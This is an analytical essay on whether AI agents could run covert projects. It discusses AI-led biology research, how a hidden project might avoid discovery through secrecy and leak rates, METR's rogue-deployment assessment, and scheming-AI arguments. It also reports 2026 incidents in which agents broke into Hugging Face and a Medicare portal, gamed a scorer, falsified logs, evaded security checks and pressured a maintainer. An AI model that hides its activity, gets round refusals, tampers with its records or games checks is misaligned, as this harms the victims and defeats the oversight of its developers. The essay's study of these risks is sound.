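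Trained scientists get much more out of a model than beginners do. In 2023, Coscientist, a research system built on GPT-4, planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. In 2026, OpenAI had a model design experiments for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. In both cases people set the goal and supplied a working laboratory, so the model didn't have to build, stock or repair one.

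Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026). It credited Claude with finding an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, collected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an odd-looking enzyme and reported it for human review. Anthropic estimated that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

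Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the technical account in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They write that records of the agents' work show Claude spotting the pattern by reading the DNA directly. Nobody yet knows what the biological system does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

Days after the announcement, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he claims his group had already analysed the data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says the AI found by itself. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude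 on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on existing knowledge and human guidance more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what Anthropic has published. If Mestre's unpublished work did reach the model, the episode would be poor evidence that an AI can discover things by itself, but it would still show that agents can search a huge database quickly.

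That search took place entirely on computers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic stated in its announcement that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists".

A second Anthropic project, from November 2026, is more informative about experiments. Vaults are hollow structures in animal and plant cells whose function is unknown. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude searched a database of 15 billion proteins for signs of vaults in simpler organisms, then helped choose 44 genes for testing. Scientists put the genes into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced proteins that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

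Those numbers arguably support Kelly's view. The 44 genes were selected in an enormous search, and most of them still didn't work. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments. But Anthropic also reports that Claude helped cut the time needed to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, and that it built a structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. Biology limits how fast a cell grows, but the three-day purification time evidently had more to do with the method people had been using.

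How much credit Claude deserves for this is again unclear. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier. He found it hard to say how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's huge resources. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thought the work relied on ordinary biological experiments at least as much as on AI.

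Anthropic's laboratory is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human help, according to The Insider. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Until they can, an AI that needs new experiments will also need a person to do the lab work.

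## Keeping the work hidden

Anyone an AI hires to do the lab work can tell others about it. The sceptics' fifth premise was that secrecy fails as a project grows. The reply was that a project can stay hidden because nobody has a reason to look. Both can be true of the same project, since the people around it see different parts.

### What a project has to hide

A covert project can hide that it exists, what it is for, or that an AI controls it.

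| Secret | Who must not find out | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Owners of the computers or premises, neighbours, the authorities | Unexplained computing, power use or deliveries |
| Purpose | Workers, suppliers, banks, inspectors | Purchases that don't fit the cover story |
| AI control | Officials, business partners, often the staff | A manager nobody can ever meet |

An agent on somebody else's server might hide its existence for a while. A building is much harder to hide, so most physical projects would have to look like something legal, as Steinhardt's robot factory and Karnofsky's headquarters do. Everything the project buys then has to fit the cover story. A furniture workshop, for example, could not easily explain a delivery of laboratory incubators.

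Hiding AI control may be fairly easy as long as the business runs by email. Mona wrote to Swedish officials under her colleagues' names. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that edited a wiki under a username that looked like its administrator's, but with one Latin letter replaced by a near-identical Cyrillic one. Email is no longer enough when someone asks for a meeting or an identity document. A criminal who uses an AI as a tool can go to the meeting, but then has to hide their own part in the project.

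Payments and purchases leave records with other people. Banks record who paid whom, and most countries require them to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Suppliers record what they sold and where they sent it. No supplier sees the whole list of orders, and each order may look ordinary even if the list doesn't. Spreading purchases over several companies therefore helps until an investigator combines the records, when the extra companies themselves look suspicious. Workers and neighbours also remember things that nobody wrote down, such as a smell or a van that came at night.

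Computing can leave the fullest record, because whoever runs an agent can store everything it reads and writes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long such a record can go unread. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

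Evidence of the January break-in existed for about seven months before anyone at Anthropic recognised it. That supports the view that an agent's actions can stay secret just because nobody is paying attention, but it also shows that an agent on a developer's computers can't count on its logs going unread. By contrast, someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server can delete the logs.

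### Repairing a mistake doesn't hide it

In the earlier 2,000-hour example, an agent that was often wrong could still finish a long project if it noticed nearly all its own mistakes. Noticing them helps much less in a covert project, because somebody else may notice them too.

Suppose an agent deals with outsiders 1,000 times in a year, makes 50 mistakes and repairs every one. That is a good year for an honest business, but in a covert project each mistake might also make an outsider suspicious enough to investigate.

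| Chance that a mistake leads to an investigation | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 5% | 8% |

The repairs don't change the right-hand column, and they may make things worse, since sending back the wrong pump means another conversation with the supplier. Making fewer mistakes does help. With 25 mistakes instead of 50, the 36 percent would rise to 60.

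Benchmarks mostly don't measure whether an agent can avoid suspicion. A test that scores a finished program gives full credit to an agent that made ten mistakes and corrected them. It also isn't obvious how a developer would train an agent to do this, even by accident, because a program can't check whether a stranger on the phone became suspicious the way it can check whether code runs.

A mistake that people notice does not always end a project, though. Mona's café displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf, and customers presumably laughed. Ordinary businesses send muddled emails and order the wrong things all the time, so incompetence is usually the better explanation. People who become suspicious may not know whom to tell, or may not think it worth the trouble. The percentages in the left-hand column could therefore be very low for a project that looks dull, and much higher for one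 that buys goods whose sellers have to watch for misuse.

### How often insiders talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, worked out how quickly a secret should leak from the people who know it. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula for a group of constant size is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

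- L is the probability that the secret has leaked by time t.
- t is the time in years.
- N is the number of people who know the secret.
- p is the probability that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident.

The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)ᴺ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one person talks. Grimes treats the result as the average number of leaks per year and assumes leaks occur at random. The exponential then gives the probability of at least one leak in t years.

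To estimate p, he used three secrets that had come out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic testing at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | People involved, at most | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
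|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest value, about four in a million, to give the conspirators every advantage. For 100 insiders over five years, the expected number of leaks is about 0.0004 a year, so L = 1 − exp(−5 × 0.0004), or about 0.2 percent. That is a very safe secret. But the people an AI hires through a website have no career in the secret service to protect. If each had a 1 percent chance of talking in a year, which is only an assumption, 20 of them would give

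L = 1 − exp(−(1 − 0.99²⁰)) ≈ 17 percent

after one year. The table below shows how much depends on p and on the number of people.

| Insiders | Years | p per year | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0245% (FBI) | 11% |
| 20 | 1 | 1% (assumed) | 17% |
| 20 | 3 | 1% (assumed) | 42% |
| 3 | 3 | 1% (assumed) | 9% |

The last two rows show what an AI could gain by replacing workers with machines, even if it could never do without a technician.

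The original article mishandled groups that grow or shrink. Grimes explained in *Correction* (2016) that the yearly leak rates for such groups have to be added up over time. If a project had 5 insiders for the first six months and 20 for the next six, its chance of a leak in the year would be about 11 percent. Dismissing workers doesn't reduce N, because they still know the secret.

The formula can also never give more than one expected leak per unit of time. Even if all 20 workers were certain to talk within a year, it would give the secret a 37 percent chance of surviving that year. Because of this limit, the choice of unit changes the answer for very large groups. Grimes (2016) estimated that a conspiracy of about 714,000 people would reach a 95 percent chance of failure in 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used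 the same leak rate converted to weeks and estimated only 45 weeks for 886,640 people. For 20 people the effect is small, 17 percent instead of 18.

A more serious problem is that Grimes estimated p from secrets that came out. He couldn't include secrets that nobody has exposed, so his estimate may be too high. Grimes concedes this but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff. If only 1,000 of them had known, p would be thirty times higher. Nobody knows which error is larger, and we can learn little from either about strangers hired by an AI.

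The workers may also not know the project's real purpose. Grimes counts only people who know enough to expose the deception. If only 2 of the 20 hired workers do, the chance of a leak in a year falls from 17 to 2 percent. The other 18 can still mention something odd to a friend or an inspector. Grimes left discovery by outsiders out of his model, so it underestimates the chance of exposure for any project that outsiders can see.

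Finally, the FBI case suggests that a leak ends a project only if it reaches someone who believes it and can act on it, whereas the model assumes that one leak is enough. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked at the FBI, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the faulty methods between 1992 and 1997. They ignored him until public exposure forced a review.

### Two secrets that lasted for years

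PRISM and the Tuskegee study are useful comparisons for how people organise and discover covert work, because both involved large institutions and became public through insiders. PRISM ran for five or six years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013. Doctors began the Tuskegee study in 1932. By the mid-1940s they knew penicillin cured syphilis, but they didn't give it to the men in the study. People raised ethical questions about the study in the 1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun drew public attention to it in 1972.

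Sceptics can point out that one person was enough to end each of them. Their opponents can reply that this took years, even in organisations with thousands of staff. Both points are fair, but neither project had to set up an organisation from nothing without revealing who was behind it, which would be the hardest part for an AI. A government agency already has premises, a budget, a payroll and an accepted reason to exist, so its staff and suppliers have little cause to ask who runs it. The NSA could also rely on people it had chosen and trained to keep secrets.

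An AI starting from nothing would have none of this, so it would do better to hide inside an organisation that already had a reason to run many agents and buy a lot of equipment. An AI company is an obvious candidate, since a few extra agents would hardly show in its costs.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, provides evidence about this possibility. METR studied whether agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private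 report for each company and then a public one about all four. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR found that the agents were weak at modelling adversaries, as well as at strategic judgement and stealth, as mentioned earlier. A covert project needs all three skills, since the agent has to guess what a suspicious person will check next.

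The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Cheating to complete a task shows that an agent is willing to break rules, but not that it would plan to run a secret laboratory.

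The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so people or other programs could read their reasoning and look for plans. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company found weaknesses in it.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. Agents couldn't hide a rogue deployment of significant size from a company that actively investigated, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

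METR thought that agents could plausibly start a small deployment that nobody suspects, which might be enough to send emails and rent a server. But a project lasting a year would probably have to survive at least one "active investigation". The companies are unusually well placed to investigate because they own the computers and can read what their agents write, while a landlord has neither advantage. METR's result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents could hide a project from landlords, banks and suppliers, and METR didn't test a project with physical premises.

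METR acknowledged weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and the public might never have known that it had taken part. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details are missing without a note. METR also avoided comparing companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said it made some of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, however, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

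One reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems true of any voluntary scheme. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has since announced that six people from METR will be able to enter its offices and talk to its researchers much as employees do, but companies still decide whom to let in.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second report on all four companies seems to have appeared by early November, and the later evidence on concealment comes mostly from Anthropic. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged as a limitation that these might be stronger than it believed. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic also raised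 its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that AI behaves against human intentions) from "very low" to "low". It was more concerned than before that models might make their actions harder for monitoring systems to see, though it withheld some details.

Outside checks on that report were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November, METR published a deeper assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but this assessment concerned AI doing AI research,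 not stealth. The four-company finding is therefore still the best independent evidence on concealment, even though it predates GPT-6 Astra by about six months.

### Could an AI simply wait?

If current agents are bad at stealth, an AI with hostile aims might do best to behave well until its abilities or circumstances improve. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced AI could wait a very long time because it doesn't age. It would gather resources and trust while people came to depend on it for power grids, finance and important decisions. By the time it acted openly, hardly anyone would be able to resist.

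The argument is right about a weakness in tests of behaviour, because a patient AI and a harmless one may look the same for years. For the same reason, good behaviour isn't evidence for the theory, which needs other support, such as signs of planning in a model's reasoning.

Waiting also increases the risk of discovery. Yampolskiy's AI gathers resources and steers decisions while it waits, and both leave traces. If it ran a 1 percent risk of discovery each month, it would have only a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years undetected. Cutting the monthly risk to about 0.1 percent would raise that chance to 89 percent. Old records also remain, and later investigators will have better tools for reading them. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to go through its 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, which no human team could have read in a reasonable time.

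An AI could avoid most of this exposure by doing nothing. It might still gain something, because people may give AI systems more access every year without encouragement. But it couldn't stop its developer from replacing it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5, and several decades at that pace would bring more than a hundred further versions. A copy on a private server could avoid being switched off, but it would fall behind the newer models that other people could use to find it.

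Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines this problem from the AI's side. Redwood studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, including schemers, which strategically conceal misaligned aims. In the paper's hypothetical example, a schemer finds security holes in its data centre, but none worth the risk of being caught. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable model. Replacing the schemer doesn't remove the danger, because the new model is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

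Whether the first AI should care about being replaced depends on whether its successors would pursue its aims. Redwood suggests that they might have similar aims by default, that they might reward the first AI for its help, or that the first AI might secretly influence their training. Redwood doubts that secret influence would work well, since the developer failed to give the first AI the aims it intended, and the AI would have to do better in secret with less feedback. Similar aims are more likely if a company trains each model in much the same way, but a successor with similar aims wouldn't help an AI that cares mainly about itself.

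If an AI has a 50 percent chance each year of being replaced or discovered, then, roughly, waiting a year makes sense only if the delay more than doubles its chance of success. An AI that improves slowly would therefore do better to act at once, even with poor odds. Some sceptics expect a series of such clumsy attempts, which would warn people long before a capable AI tried anything. Others reply that people would catch only the clumsy schemers, and that studying them might teach researchers little about those that hide well.

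Redwood suggests that developers offer to reward early scheming AIs for revealing their misalignment, for example with money that a foundation would spend on their behalf. This would give the AIs a better option than waiting or attacking. They would have to believe that people would keep the promise, which Redwood considers the main difficulty. If they believed it, the copies of a model running a covert project would be insiders with a reason to reveal it. Grimes's formula wouldn't apply to them, because it assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. Copies of the same model might all refuse the offer, or the first one asked might accept.

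## The unauthorised agent actions of 2026

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers without being told to attack those targets. None of the agents was running a covert project in the full sense, but these incidents are the closest thing to a test of whether an AI could run one, because the targets and the people defending them were real.

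### The July attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a routine test of OpenAI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

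Two long accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and handling of the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

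On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used, and it asked the others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

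If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 percent of the agents ever used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and recruited others to find volunteers for risky experiments. Some volunteers almost certainly ruined their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. The agents also invented rules for pausing or vetoing one another's work, though these didn't always help. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

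According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after their first foothold. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

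### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had aimed to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face came to the same view in a passage that the security writer Schneier (2026) quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the program scoring the test worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got improperly. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 percent mainly wanted to fool the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

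OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. So the most impressive teamwork by AI agents to date rested on a mistaken guess, which fits METR's earlier finding that agents were weak at strategic judgement.

The percentages are rough. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

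No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had made an attack more likely. It had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and trained the research model to be persistent. It had also set many tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. During training, some agents had earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use. OpenAI took its own measurements after the incident and reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

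### The Medicare portal and other cases

A much smaller incident is in one way better evidence that agents can break into systems unasked, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in Europe and America).

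The agent read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had clearly denied the agent access, and that the agent then found a way round this. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

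OpenAI later confirmed to a parliamentary inquiry that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things that people hadn't intended. These incidents presumably vary widely in seriousness, and OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Still, one unlucky test probably can't explain so many notifications.

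Other developers had similar cases. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July involved three organisations and went back to April. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short item on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest cases came before it. The item doesn't show how much Gemini did by itself.

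The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems in 122 test runs, or about one run in six if no run had more than one. In one case, an agent pressured a real software maintainer to accept code, and the maintainer refused. This count is useful because it includes runs in which nothing went wrong, whereas the other incidents became known only because something did. OpenAI has described incidents involving the institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

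### How long it took to find out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Longest delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | From 12 May | Partly by about 26 May | 5 August | 12 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's part: 21 July) | 5 days (OpenAI's part: 10 days) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 14 weeks |
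| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September | About 8 months |
| Gemini, three companies | May | By September | September | About 4 months |

The Hugging Face break-in is the exception because the victim was monitoring for attacks. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it used a language model to sort through security signals, and that combining those signals revealed the break-in. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

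Nobody at Medicare noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, and it took another week to reach the prime minister's office. As with the FBI whistleblower's letters, the warning did little until it reached someone who could act on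 it. Australia is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents.

### Hidden actions and unwatched ones

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide what they were doing, mostly from other programs. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them, apparently as experiments. Their reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer. They also worked around automatic security checks and gave malicious files dull, innocent-sounding descriptions.

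The agents rarely reasoned about how to deceive people, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. They also wrote down their plans, including the dishonest ones, in reasoning that OpenAI could read afterwards. The investigators acknowledge that they might have missed a few subtler attempts at deception.

The agents' activity stayed secret far more because of inattention than deception. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the first message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' heavy activity brought down the shared package store. After finding that agents had taken control of the store, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message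 board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood at the time what the message board meant.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again to report stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found in a separate investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because they had been part of the attack. That was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

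An attacker that works at inhuman speed reveals that it is a machine, but not who runs it. Hugging Face knew almost at once that an AI was attacking it, yet didn't know whose AI it was for about a week.

In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found no other agent that alerted a human to the attack, and between three and six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. This is discouraging for Redwood's hope that copies of a model might expose one another, although nobody had offered these agents a reward or given them an obvious person to tell.

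### Scoring the incidents

| Requirement | What the agents managed | What a covert project would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Chose targets and methods without human instructions | An aim that lasts beyond one test |
| Coordination | About 1,200 agents sharing work | Cooperation with people |
| Resources | The developer's computers, leaked passwords, free online services | Money, and computers that others can't switch off |
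| Duration | Several days | Months |
| Physical effect | None | Premises, machines and materials |
| Concealment | Up to several months, largely through inattention | Secrecy from people who are actively looking |

The agents scored best on coordination. Project Vend had suggested that copies of one model might share blind spots, and these copies did share a false belief about the scorer. But they also divided up difficult work, passed on what they had learned and did things that the investigators doubt a single agent could have done. It may therefore be wrong to picture a covert project as the work of one agent with a 16-hour horizon, because a group can continue after its members stop if one of them has left good notes.

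Notes and habits outlasted the agents that produced them. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, but within two days, agents running a model that had trained while the board existed set up another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Neither case required an agent to plan months ahead. Both depended on OpenAI continuing to run tests. The attack had mostly faded by the time Hugging Face shut out the last agents, because so many had stopped running.

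The agents were good at finding access to resources and never had to pay for any. They used four outside accounts in the Hugging Face attack, including one for storage, and most of the 100 recent joiners showed a broader interest in collecting credentials or shared infrastructure. The computing would have been expensive for anyone else. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of credits just to analyse the records.

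None of the agents moved anything in the physical world or got what they wanted from a person. During the attack, one agent found a way to send email and considered politely asking a researcher for access to a dataset. It asked for permission on the message board, but another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first gave up the idea. This is odd, because the agents were already in the middle of a break-in. In the British tests, the software maintainer refused an agent's request. Both cases are weak evidence about what an AI that could pay people would achieve.

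### Two readings of 2026

People who worry about AI takeover see the incidents as proof that models can act in the world without being asked. One of the three investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. ExploitGym had told its agents to break into software, so a sceptic could say that they merely picked the wrong target. That doesn't explain the Medicare portal incident, where the agent had a research question and met a refusal.

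On a sceptical reading, these were short, digital episodes on the developers' own computers, and the agents were only trying to finish their tasks, such as passing a test or finding a statistic. Several hundred of them had extraordinary access to a company's systems, but there is no sign that they tried to use it to get money or establish a lasting base outside OpenAI's tests. The agent handing out the most assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no connection to its own task.

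That is evidence against the idea that today's models already pursue hidden long-term aims, but it is less reassuring about agents with long tasks. If somebody gave an agent a year-long project with a physical result, the same habits of ignoring refusals and using other people's accounts would help it do the work, and the person might never ask how the work was getting done. Poor stealth would still hinder the agents, which overloaded a server, left their reasoning in the logs and set off alarms at both companies.

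The logs also matter because much of what the public knows about 2026 comes from searching records like these, which only an organisation that kept them can do. According to Information Age, OpenAI has said that it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it couldn't tell whether the agents were using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. The developer got in touch four days later, but no developer could have done so if the agents had been using an open-weight model on a private server.
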